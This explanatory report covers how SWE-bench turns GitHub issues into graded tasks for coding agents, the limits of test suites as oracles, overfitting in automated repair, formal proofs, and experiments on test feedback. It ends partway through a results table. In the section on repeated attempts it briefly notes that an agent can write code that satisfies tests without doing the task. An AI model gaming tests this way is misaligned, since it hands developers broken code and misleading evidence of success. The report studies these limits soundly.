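# Coding agents on GitHub issues: what automated tests verify and why human review is still used

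## How a GitHub issue becomes a test for a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that works on source code in a loop, reading files, editing them, running commands and reading the output until it submits a change. AI companies usually report their agents' ability as a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading. From 2024 until early 2026, the standard benchmark was a version of SWE-bench. Its tasks are real bug reports and feature requests that projects received on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and work on it together. It grades an agent's changes by running those projects' automated tests. Ganhotra notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that AI labs promote new models with these scores and companies use them to decide which tools to buy.

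These tests typically run in minutes and don't require human judgment. But they check only what someone thought to test, and many software teams still have a person review each change before accepting it. People disagree about how much of that review the tests can replace.

### From bug report to merged fix

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. Its function `kernS` turns a formula typed as text into a mathematical expression. Someone found that it crashed on the formula `(2*x)/(x-1)` and filed an issue, which is GitHub's name for a bug report or feature request on a project's page. In a few lines, the issue gave the code that triggered the crash and Python's error message about a variable, `kern`, that the function had used before giving it a value. OpenAI reprinted the issue in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) as an example of a clear report.

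A contributor then wrote a repair. Programmers call a set of edits like this a patch, and a patch that someone proposes to a project, together with the discussion of it, a pull request. The contributor also added a test, a short piece of code that runs part of the program and compares the result with the right answer. Here it took one line:

`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

This line fails on the old code, because the function crashes, and passes on the repaired code. After the merge, it becomes part of SymPy's test suite, the collection of checks that a project builds up over the years. Many projects run their suite automatically on every proposed change, a practice called continuous integration, so contributors soon learn whether a patch has broken something elsewhere.

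The last step belongs to a maintainer, who can merge the pull request, ask for revisions or turn it down, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the tests. A patch may duplicate existing code or commit the project to behavior that nobody wants to support. Some maintainers also care who or what wrote the code. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in 2026 that SQLite, a widely used database engine, had published instructions for agents saying that it does not accept agent-written code. Its developers will look at a concise pull request as a proof of concept and then rewrite the change themselves.

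Once a maintainer has merged a fix like the one for `kernS`, the project's public history contains everything a benchmark needs: the code before the fix, a description of the bug, a human-written solution, and a test that fails before the fix and passes after it.

### The agent's loop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a complete run on one such task in *Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (January 2025). The scaffold, the software that supplies a model's tools, prompts and loop, was small. It gave the model a prompt, a tool for running terminal commands, and a tool for viewing and editing files.

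The model first viewed the structure of the repository, the project's folder of code. Next it wrote a short script that followed the steps in the issue, and ran it to confirm that the fault occurred. It then edited the source code and ran the script again to check whether the fault was gone. An agent can also run the project's existing test suite and revise the edit if something else has broken. In this run the model submitted its patch after 12 steps, and the patch passed the task's tests. Other runs took more than a hundred turns, and in some the model kept trying until it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

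The agent cannot see the tests that decide its grade. It can iterate only on its own script and the project's existing tests, so the quality of its feedback depends partly on how well it has understood the issue. Anthropic found that the model often treated a task as solved when its patch went on to fail the hidden tests. Sometimes the model had fixed a symptom when the task required a deeper change. In other cases, which Anthropic thought less fair, the patch solved the problem but did not match what the original tests required.

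In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang gave four reasons why agents do particularly well at coding: automated tests can check whether a solution works, agents can revise their work in response to the results, the problems are clearly defined, and there are objective ways to measure how good the output is. They cited SWE-bench as evidence that agents could solve real GitHub issues. But although tests help to show that code works, they wrote, "human review remains crucial for ensuring solutions align with broader system requirements."

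Schluntz and Zhang drew on work with customers and on Anthropic's own agents, and they reported no experiment on either half of the claim. The run described above illustrates their points about verification and feedback well enough. Their point about objective measurement is harder to reconcile with their caveat. If a change can work and still fit badly into the system around it, tests measure only part of its quality, and how large a part is an empirical question.

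### How SWE-bench turns old fixes into tasks

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) automated the search for fixes like the one in SymPy. They reasoned that popular projects tend to have better tests and clearer rules for contributors, so they started from the most downloaded Python packages of August 2023 and collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 repositories.

A pull request stayed in the pool if the maintainers had merged it, it changed at least one test file, and its title, description or commit messages linked it to an issue with a phrase such as "fixes #24". That left 11,407 candidates. The researchers then installed each project as it stood before the fix and ran the relevant tests with and without the human patch. They dropped candidates that failed to install or run, and those in which no test went from failing to passing. They also tried to remove tasks whose tests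 called a function or class that the human patch had introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. The final set had 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests they began with. The web framework Django supplied 850 of them, and Flask, another web framework, supplied 11.

Every task that passes these filters has a written report, a fix that maintainers accepted and a test whose result changes with the fix. Code reorganizations that don't change behavior and proposals that maintainers discussed and dropped would rarely qualify.

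For each task, the researchers split the human pull request by file. They used the changes to test files for grading and kept the remaining changes as the reference patch, also called the gold patch. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. It does not see the reference patch or the new tests.

To grade a submission, a program restores the old code, adds the test files from the human pull request, applies the agent's patch and runs those files. It then checks the results of two lists of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they show whether the agent has fixed the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, so they show whether the agent has broken something that used to work. The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, and a test with no result counts as a failure.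 The average task has about 121 tests, and a patch that passes 120 of them scores zero. The resolve rate is the percentage of tasks resolved.

In 60% of tasks, a single fail-to-pass test determines whether the issue counts as fixed. A median of 51 further tests per task check that existing behavior still works. These come only from the files that the human pull request touched, and the rest of the project's test suite does not run.

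Tests can catch mistakes in code that looks plausible. Jimenez and colleagues describe a task from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. According to the issue, Sphinx formatted one section heading wrongly when a certain setting was on. A model found the right function and rewrote it, but its version behaved as though the setting were always on. One of the tests checked the output with the setting off, so the patch failed.

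Claude 2, the best model in the original study, resolved only 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45 of 2,294. A keyword search picked out files that seemed relevant, the researchers pasted them into the prompt, and the model wrote its patch in a single reply without running anything, so it was not working as an agent. At one of the prompt lengths they tried, the search missed every file that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. When the researchers supplied exactly the files that the human fix had changed, Claude 2 still resolved only 4.8%.

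In the paper that introduced the benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues also read 11 of the generated patches. The models tended to write primitive code that ignored the surrounding libraries and conventions, whereas the human fixes often improved the code's structure and prevented later problems. They concluded that relying on tests alone was "insufficient to guarantee reliable performance," because the models' code could be less thorough, efficient or readable than a person's. With so few examples, all from weak models, this is limited evidence about agents in 2026, but Anthropic raised the same concern a year after the paper.

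### SWE-bench Verified

By the summer of 2024, OpenAI was using SWE-bench to track its models' ability to act autonomously, which it treats as a risk category. Its staff had found tasks that looked hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to skill, and they worried that the benchmark understated the models' abilities.

A task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn shows the difficulty. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` option and asked whether they had missed something. The maintainers had decided to retire the option, and the hidden test required a warning with the exact wording they had agreed on while discussing the pull request. An agent would have failed if it made the option work, or if it guessed that the option was being retired but worded the warning differently.

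OpenAI recruited 93 developers experienced in Python, gave them a qualifying exercise, and had them examine 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings for each question and discarded any task that scored 2 or more on either, along with tasks that had other major problems. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks. It then selected 500 of the remaining tasks, taking as many of the longer ones as it could and choosing the rest at random, and released them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

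The two rated questions concerned unfairness to the agent. Neither asked whether a wrong patch could pass. Reviewers could report that in a free-text field, where OpenAI gave tests that are easy to game as an example of something to flag, but they did not rate it for every task. The SymPy fix is a case in point. A reviewer gave its test the best possible rating, with the comment that it would cover all possible solutions. The test tries one formula, the one in the issue. A patch that handled that formula and crashed on a similar one would satisfy it, unless some other test in the file happened to fail. "Verified" therefore means that experienced developers thought a competent solution could pass, which is a weaker assurance than the name suggests. (Later work found both flawed tasks that this review had missed and incorrect patches that pass.)

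The 500 tasks that survived are mostly small. Nearly half come from Django, and 87% are bug fixes. Reviewers estimated that about 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025). Fixes in the shortest category, under 15 minutes, change five lines on average. In one Django task, reprinted in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the site accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The human fix replaces the last symbol of a search pattern in two places. The time estimates may be too low. Brand and Denain cite a small trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks from the shortest category.

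### What a score measures

A resolve rate measures a model together with its scaffold, the software around the model. In 2024 the scaffold could matter more than the model. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, depending on the scaffold. Brand and Denain measured 33% for a DeepSeek model with their own tools, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with another scaffold. When the research group Epoch AI reran key models in February 2026 after upgrading its scaffold, test environments and text limits, their scores rose significantly.

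The gap between scaffolds seems to have narrowed as models improved. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team announced that mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about a hundred lines of Python, reached 65% on the Verified set. The evaluation company Vals AI adopted it for nearly all its runs, giving every model only a command line. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard, GPT-5.5 resolves 82.6% of tasks with this scaffold, 76.4% with OpenAI's coding tool Codex and 76.2% with a tool from the company Factory. The six-point difference is still about 30 of the 500 tasks, which is larger than the difference between many neighboring models on the leaderboard.

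The usual score is also based on a single attempt, which researchers write as pass@1. Some scaffolds generate several candidate patches and select one to submit, which raises both the score and the cost. Brand and Denain recommend the single-attempt score because it is closer to what a person using a coding tool gets.

The benchmark also ends at the agent's first submission, with no reviewer comments on the patch. A human contributor can revise a pull request in response to objections, sometimes over weeks. The benchmark may therefore understate what an agent could achieve with a reviewer's help, and a resolved task does not show whether a reviewer would have objected.

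### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Resolve rates rose from about 2% to 97% in three years. The table shows some of the steps. The June 2026 figure comes from a comparison that R&D World (2026) compiled from the technical documents AI companies publish with their models. The rows above the last one are historical, and several of the models in them are long out of date.

| Date of report | Model or system | Task set | Resolve rate | Source |
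|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2, single reply | Full SWE-bench | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| August 2024 | Top agents on the leaderboard | Full SWE-bench | 20% | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o, best open scaffold | Verified | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | Verified | 49% | Anthropic |
| June 2025 | Claude 3.7, custom scaffold | Verified | 70.2% | Brand and Denain |
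| February 2026 | Best reported result | Verified | 80.9% | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Verified | 95.5% | R&D World |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5, minimal scaffold | Verified | 97.0% | Vals AI |

The rows do not form a single series. Systems that wrote patches without running code gave way to agents that could run it between the first and second rows, and the tasks changed between the second and third. Cleaning up the tasks doubled GPT-4o's best score, from 16% on the full set to 33.2% on Verified, with no change to the model. OpenAI argued that a shift toward easier tasks did not fully explain the increase, since scores also rose within each difficulty level.

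Results from one evaluator using one scaffold give a better view of the models themselves. On the Vals AI leaderboard, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, resolves 69.0% of the Verified tasks, while Claude Opus 5 resolves 97.0%. The gap is much wider on the 42 tasks that reviewers estimated would take one to four hours, where GPT-5 resolves 26% and Claude Opus 5 resolves 90%. High scores have also become cheap, with DeepSeek V4 Pro reaching 96.4% at about ten cents a task. Part of the improvement in scores may come from memorization, because the tasks and their solutions have been public for years. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, citing flawed tests and evidence that some of the answers were in models' training data.

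Because scores on the benchmark have so little room to rise, Vals AI no longer runs it on new models, and 97.0% may be one of its last records. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached about 80% on that too, The Decoder reported. Newer launches use other tests. When the coding-tool company Cognition released a model on November 24, 2026, its main results table covered five benchmarks but not SWE-bench Verified. The highest score on one of the five, FrontierCode 2.0, was 47.3%, for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026).

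The tasks have also grown larger. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) contains 100 change requests that working engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects, chosen to be hard for current models. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines, compared with an average of about 33 for the human fixes in the original SWE-bench. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant. These scores include partial credit, so they are not resolve rates. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full marks in all five of its runs. The graders also go beyond the rule that every test must pass. They include conditions that a patch must meet regardless of what else it gets right, which are meant to capture what a maintainer would refuse to merge.

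## Theory: what a passed test suite can establish

Every test needs an input and the right answer for it. Software can choose many of the inputs, but supplying the answers is harder. Testers call whatever separates right behavior from wrong an "oracle", and the difficulty of obtaining one is the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and concluded that research on generating inputs had advanced much further than research on judging outputs.

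Some test oracles are easy to automate. Almost no program should crash, so a fuzzing tool can run a program on random inputs and report every crash. The previous version of a program can serve as an oracle for behavior that should stay the same. Neither helps with behavior that a fix should change, because the old version gets that behavior wrong. Barr and colleagues write that where no automatic oracle is adequate, the final source is a person who knows the informal expectations, the norms and the subject matter. For a SWE-bench task, that person was usually the contributor who fixed the bug and wrote down the expected result.

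Even when its expected answers are correct, a test suite covers very few cases. A function that returns the median of three 32-bit integers has 2^96 possible inputs, or about 8 × 10^28. One suite for such a function, used in an experiment described below, has seven tests, so a pass shows only that the function is right on those seven inputs. People infer that it is right on the others because a programmer who gets all seven right has usually understood the task. That inference is only as reliable as the assumption about how the code was written.

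### Wishes, issues and tests

In a coding task, what people want, what the issue says and what the tests check can differ. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django task where the issue asked for a change to how PostgreSQL's command-line client is launched, with the database password in an environment variable. Environment variables must be strings, so the human fix converts the password to a string first. The original test used only the password `secret`, which is already a string. Twenty-five patches without the conversion passed, though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

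Yu and colleagues call this a semantic blind spot, meaning that the test runs the relevant line but doesn't check the property that matters. They distinguish it from a coverage gap, where no test runs the line. Software can find coverage gaps by recording which lines execute. Finding a blind spot requires some idea of what the code should do, and here that idea came from the human fix. People could still disagree about whether Django needs to accept numeric passwords.

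Tests can also require more than the issue does. In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting called `default_bind` listed several addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, which the issue does not specify. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write a test for the same issue. The model's test ignored the order but required an error when the setting was empty, which the issue does not specify either. It failed on the old code and passed on the human fix, as a good test should. Yet about half of the patches that pass the official tests failed the model's test, and about a third of those that fail the official tests passed it.

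A false accept is a wrong or incomplete patch that passes the tests, and a false reject is a correct patch that fails them. The hidden test in the scikit-learn task would produce false rejects because it required one exact wording for a warning. Barr and colleagues call an oracle, such as a test suite, sound if everything it accepts is correct and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. They note that oracles cannot in general be both.

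### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that a share *c* of an agent's patches are correct. Let *s* be the chance that a correct patch passes the tests, and *f* the chance that a wrong one does. Then a share *cs* of all patches are correct and pass, while a share (1 − *c*)*f* are wrong and pass. Dividing the correct passes by all passes gives the share of accepted patches that are correct:

`cs / (cs + (1 - c)f)`

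Suppose 60% of patches are correct (*c* = 0.6), and the suite passes 95% of correct patches (*s* = 0.95) and 20% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.2). Of 100 patches, 60 are correct and 57 of those pass. The other 40 are wrong and 8 of those pass. The suite therefore rejects 32 wrong patches and 3 correct ones. Of the 65 patches it accepts, 57 (about 88%) are correct and 8 are still wrong.

The share of accepted patches that are correct depends heavily on how often the agent is right. With the same test suite, 98% of accepted patches are correct if the agent is right 90% of the time, but 54% are correct if it is right 20% of the time. Passing the tests is therefore weaker evidence of correctness on a hard task than on an easy one, even if the tests are equally good.

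The false-accept chance *f* also varies with the agent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 older models on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, and used a larger set of tests to decide which solutions were correct. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a small model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, probably because a strong model's mistakes are near misses. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) seems to report the reverse, that passing solutions from weaker models are more often wrong. Both can be true because a stronger model also has a higher *c*, so it produces fewer wrong solutions for the tests to miss. If correct solutions always pass, a model that is right 10% of the time with *f* = 0.015 has 88% of its accepted solutions correct, while one that is right 90% of the time with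 *f* = 0.31 has 97% correct.

False rejects reduce the number of correct patches accepted more than they reduce the share of accepted patches that are correct. In the study by Lu and colleagues, tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected about 89% of wrong patches but accepted only 50% of correct ones, averaged over 619 tasks. With *c* = 0.6, roughly 87% of the accepted patches would be correct, almost the same as in the first example, but only 30 of the 60 correct patches would be accepted, compared with 57 in that example.

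### Repeated attempts

The calculation so far assumes a single attempt. In practice, an agent can run a project's suite repeatedly, and some scaffolds generate patches until one passes. With a stricter suite, where *f* = 0.05, a wrong patch has a 5% chance of passing. If an agent makes 20 independent wrong attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

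Repeated attempts can lower the share of accepted patches that are correct. Suppose an agent is given 100 tasks, of which it always solves 60 and can never solve 40, with *s* still at 0.95. After one attempt at each, the suite accepts 57 correct patches and 2 wrong ones, so 97% of the accepted patches are correct. If the agent may try up to 20 times per task, nearly all 60 solvable tasks end in a correct patch, but about 26 of the unsolvable ones end in a wrong patch that passes, and the share falls to 70%.

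Retrying lowers the average quality of accepted patches because some tasks are harder than others. Iyengar proves that if every attempt at a task has the same chance of being correct, retrying raises the chance of ending with a correct patch toward the ratio given above, but never beyond it. The quality of accepted patches on that task stays constant. Across many tasks, the easy ones pass after a try or two, so later attempts fall on the hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be an accident. Stroebl and colleagues observed this pattern on HumanEval. They also estimated when an agent should stop retrying. If an accepted bug did four times as much harm as a correct solution did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing cost nothing. If the harm from a bug was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

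The 64% figure illustrates how repeated attempts can raise the chance of a false accept, but it is not a forecast, because real attempts are not independent. If a model makes the same mistake 20 times, the chance stays near 5%. Feedback raises the chance, since an agent that reads a failure message can aim its next edit at that test. An agent can even write code to satisfy the tests without doing the task.

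An agent that retries can often overcome a false reject by producing a different correct patch, but each extra attempt is another chance for a false accept. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study in which agents rebuilt old software from its specifications, reports 28 defects in its own graders. Twenty-four were false rejects and only two were false accepts, but the study identifies false accepts as the kind that can limit what retrying achieves. SWE-bench partly avoids this problem by hiding its grading tests and, in the usual setup, running them on one submission. A maintainer who sees a pull request that passes all checks usually doesn't know how many earlier versions failed.

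### Overfitting in automated program repair

Researchers encountered this problem years before language models could fix bugs. Program-repair tools of the early 2010s, such as GenProg, took a faulty program and its tests and tried many small edits until every test passed. The edits mostly deleted code or copied lines from elsewhere in the program. The resulting patches often overfitted, meaning they passed the tests without making the program behave correctly in general.

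In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) measured this by withholding one set of tests from the repair tools. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for a C course. Each program had two independent test suites, one that the instructor had written from the assignment and one that came mostly from a tool exploring every branch of a model solution. GenProg and a second tool, TrpAutoRepair, produced patches that passed the instructor's tests for 60% and 57% of the faulty versions they attempted. The median patch from each tool passed only 75% of the withheld suite. Programs that had passed most of their tests before the repair were often worse after it.

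One assignment was to write a function that returns the median of three numbers. A student's version failed one of the instructor's seven tests and one of the six in the second suite. One of the patches GenProg produced using the second suite made the function return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests had a second number smaller than the first, and its correct answer happened to be the third number, so the patch passed all six. On the instructor's suite, the patch fixed the original failure but broke two cases that had worked, returning 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8.

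Smith and colleagues also found that larger suites reduced overfitting, and that tests written from the requirements guided the tools better than generated tests did. The students overfitted about as much as the tools. They saw only how many of the instructor's tests their programs had passed, not the tests themselves, so repeated scoring can be enough to cause overfitting.

Results were worse on large programs. GenProg's developers had reported fixing 55 of 105 defects in real C software. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the patches. For 37 of the 55 defects, no patch produced the right output even on the test inputs, because some test scripts checked only that the program had exited normally. GenProg had correctly fixed 2 of the remaining 18. Of the 110 patches that passed proper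 tests, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, and some introduced security holes. The researchers also built Kali, a tool that could do little except delete or disable code. It did at least as well as GenProg, finding correct patches for 3 defects and passing patches for 27.

Qi and colleagues also noticed that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what the program did, not bugs. The old version failed a test of the new behavior, and a repair tool had no way to distinguish that failure from one caused by a bug.

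Unlike modern agents, these tools could not read an issue, so their figures are little guide to how often agents are wrong today. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) also found overfitting in repair tools that derive patches from logical constraints rather than by blind search. Qi and colleagues concluded that a test suite good enough for human developers may not be good enough for a machine with less context. How much that applies to an agent depends on how well it understands the project, but it still applies to some extent. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests, they rejected about a fifth of the previously passing patches from 30 leading agents.

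### Which requirements a test can express

Schluntz and Zhang wrote that human review remains crucial for "broader system requirements" but did not define the term. The table sorts some requirements the term likely covers by what an automated check can establish about them.

| Requirement | What a check can express | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Expected results on chosen inputs | Inputs that nobody chose |
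| Compatibility | Old results that must not change | Uses of the software that no test records |
| Performance | A time or memory limit on a sample workload | Whether the limit and workload are realistic |
| Security | Known attacks fail and random inputs cause no crash | Attacks that nobody has thought of |
| Architecture | Fixed rules, such as which modules may use which | Whether the design makes later changes easier |
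| Readability | Proxies such as line length | Whether a colleague can follow the code |
| Project conventions | Written rules on naming and formatting | Customs that nobody has written down |
| Whether the project wants the change | Almost nothing | Nearly the whole question |

Behavior, compatibility, performance and security concern what happens when a program runs. Tests can check this, and a team that finds a gap can usually add a test for it. Architecture, readability and conventions mostly concern the source code itself. Two programs can give the same results at the same speed even if one is much harder to understand, and a test that only runs them can't detect that difference. Tools that inspect the source code can enforce fixed rules, but Stroebl and colleagues note that simplicity and modularity are harder to check automatically.

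Passing tests may still be indirect evidence of code quality. On HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues found that incorrect solutions that passed the tests followed naming, commenting and length guidelines less often than correct solutions did. A better suite would therefore have rejected some untidy code along with the incorrect code. But this is a correlation in short functions, and it does little to help catch a correct patch that duplicates something the project already has.

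Whether a project wants a change depends on its plans and on who will maintain the result. SQLite, for example, refuses agent-written code regardless of how the patch behaves.

### Better tests and formal proofs

More tests can strengthen a weak suite, as the program-repair results show, and agents may be able to write them with little effort. But each new test needs an expected answer, which brings back the oracle problem. When Lu and colleagues had 12 agent configurations write tests, the best one produced a fully reliable suite for 9.2% of the tasks. That is a demanding standard, because the suite had to reproduce the bug and classify every candidate patch (about 130 per task on average) as the official tests did.

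In formal proof, a programmer states in a logical language what the code must do for every permitted input, and a proof checker confirms each step of an argument that it does so. For example, lean-zip, a file-compression library written in the proof language Lean, includes a proof that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original exactly. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) points out that this proof covers every input under one gibibyte, and that no test suite could support such a claim.

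The obvious objection to formal verification used to be the labor it required, but that objection is now much weaker. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, built lean-zip with Claude Code in about two months. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that agents working with almost no human labor produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three existing codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that as developers accept code with little or no review, formal specifications become the only scalable way to check it against what the user meant. *lf-lean*, from Theorem Labs, describes unverified software engineering, in contrast to verified, as "bottlenecked on human review".

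A proof covers only what its theorem states, and it relies on the software underneath. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how fuzzing the lean-zip library exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that runs compiled Lean programs. The same campaign, of about 105 million runs, also found a way to make the library hang or crash through an unverified part. Proof checkers can have bugs as well. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Trail of Bits got Lean to accept a bogus proof through a flaw that Lean's developers have since fixed. Such faults are rare, and engineers can repair them.

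The specification is the harder problem. Taken alone, lean-zip's theorem would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that both left every file unchanged. The proof would be valid even though the program compressed nothing. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) makes the general point that a checked proof establishes correctness relative to a formal contract, and that someone must separately ensure that the contract captures the requirement. According to *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), translating requirements into formal specifications becomes the bottleneck as agents get better at writing code and proofs. Researchers are trying to automate that step too, but when a generated specification is faithful to the problem is still a central question in *AuXSpec* (2026).

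Proofs could still save reviewers a lot of work. The lean-zip theorem is three lines long, and a person can judge it much faster than the code it describes. Proofs save the most work when the desired behavior can be stated briefly but is hard to implement, as in compression or cryptography. They save less when the specification would be nearly as long as the program, as with many user interfaces and business rules. Reviewers also decide some things that a specification of behavior doesn't cover. A proof that scikit-learn's `copy` option worked as documented would not have shown an agent that the maintainers had decided to retire it.

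## Controlled experiments: how much test feedback helps an agent

Tests also influence which patch an agent submits. An agent can run tests while it works and use the results to revise its code. When a scaffold has generated several candidate patches, it can use tests to choose one. Before a model is released, its developer can use tests as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes behavior that earns a high score more likely.

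Researchers can measure each effect of test feedback by changing the tests available to the agent and keeping the model and tasks the same. They almost always score the patches with a benchmark's hidden tests, so an improvement means that more patches pass this second set of tests. These experiments cannot show whether a maintainer would merge more of them.

### Feedback during a run

Most coding agents follow the edit-and-test loop of early systems such as SWE-agent, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024. The output of each test run goes into the model's prompt, where a failure message can point to a faulty line or reveal a case that the patch missed. Lin, Zhu and colleagues counted the test runs in 7,745 public logs of agents working on SWE-bench in *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) and found an average of 8.8 per task. SWE-agent with GPT-4 averaged about three, while some later combinations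 of agent and model averaged nearly 19.

Agentless, also introduced in 2024 by Xia and colleagues, had no such loop. It located the fault, wrote patches and validated them in a fixed sequence, and its scores were competitive with those of agents at the time. This raised doubts about the value of repeated testing, but Agentless left out the whole loop, including the test runs, so its results could not isolate the effect of the test runs.

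Lin and colleagues kept the agent loop the same and varied only the agent's access to test runs. They used 200 tasks, half from SWE-bench Lite and half from SWE-bench Verified, and three agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with a small Qwen model. Each agent attempted every task under five conditions, ranging from no test runs to unlimited ones, for 3,000 attempts in total. In the strictest condition, the prompt told the agent not to run tests, and the project's dependencies were missing.

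Running tests made little difference to how many tasks the agents resolved. Claude Code resolved 63% of the Lite tasks without test runs and 64% with unlimited runs. On Verified, it resolved 64% without test runs and 67% with unlimited runs. Codex resolved 74% without and 73% with them on Lite, and 73% without and 75% with them on Verified. Across these four comparisons, unlimited testing added an average of 1.25 percentage points. OpenCode resolved 10% of its tasks either way. None of the differences was statistically significant. Without tests, Claude Code used less than half as many tokens and took about half the time.

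These results do not show that testing is useless. Each comparison covered only 100 tasks, and Lin and colleagues could not rule out a difference of more than five points in five of the six comparisons. Claude Code resolved 63% of the Verified tasks when they used software to block its test commands, four points less than with unlimited testing. Contamination could also hide a benefit, because a model that has memorized a fix gains less from testing it. Only 24% of Claude Code's patches and 1% of Codex's were identical with and without testing, which is evidence against verbatim recall, but a model could still have a general memory of the bug.

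Two patterns in the logs may explain why testing helped so little. On the tasks they solved, Claude Code and Codex nearly always found a correct file without running anything, and more than half of their attempts involved a single edit. On the tasks they failed in both conditions, the agents' own tests were often misleading. When the agents tested their patches on these tasks, the tests passed at least once in 81% of Claude Code's failures and in all of Codex's. Testing did not clearly help more on harder bugs. Of the 13 Verified tasks whose human fix changed at least four separate places, Claude Code resolved six without tests and three with them.

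An agent can run the project's existing tests or write its own. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of writing new test files by changing the prompt for four models on all 500 Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 originally wrote new test files for only 12 tasks. When asked to write them, it did so for nearly all the tasks but still solved 359. It solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. With a similar request, Gemini 3 Pro went from 371 solved tasks to 366.

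Chen and colleagues asked the other two models not to write new test files, though the agents could still run existing tests and quick checks from the command line. Kimi K2 Thinking went from 317 solved tasks to 304, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner from 300 to 291, while their input tokens fell by 49% and 33%. Again, neither drop in solved tasks was statistically significant. But Kimi's result is compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so Chen and colleagues do not conclude that the prompts were equally effective.

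Many of the files that agents call tests do not check much. The five models that wrote enough of them to analyze used more print statements, which display a value for the model to read, than assertions, which fail automatically if a condition is false. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about four print statements for every assertion. The model has to judge whether a printed value is right, so misunderstanding the issue can affect that judgment as well as the patch.

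### When the quality of the tests changes

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, varied who wrote the tests rather than how much agents tested, as the experiments above did. They were concerned that an agent might overlook a case, such as a function receiving an empty list, and then fix and test only the ordinary case, so that the patch would pass with the bug still there.

A second agent wrote the test from the issue and the old code, without seeing the patch. Software checked that the test failed on the old code, then locked the test. The repair agent wrote a first patch, received the test's output and could revise the patch up to five times. It could also submit a patch that failed the test if it judged the test to be wrong.

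The process worked as intended on one Django task, where the patch had to enforce a rule about the type of the `real_apps` argument. The first version checked the type only if the argument was non-empty, so it did not check empty lists. The second agent's test used an empty list, and the patch failed it. The repair agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, and the test passed.

The table gives average resolve rates over three runs, with the repair model in the column heading.

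| Source of the test | Qwen-3.5-35B, Verified | GPT-5.6, Verified | GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test (first patch) | 61.2% | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 57.3% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 85.7% | 62.3% |
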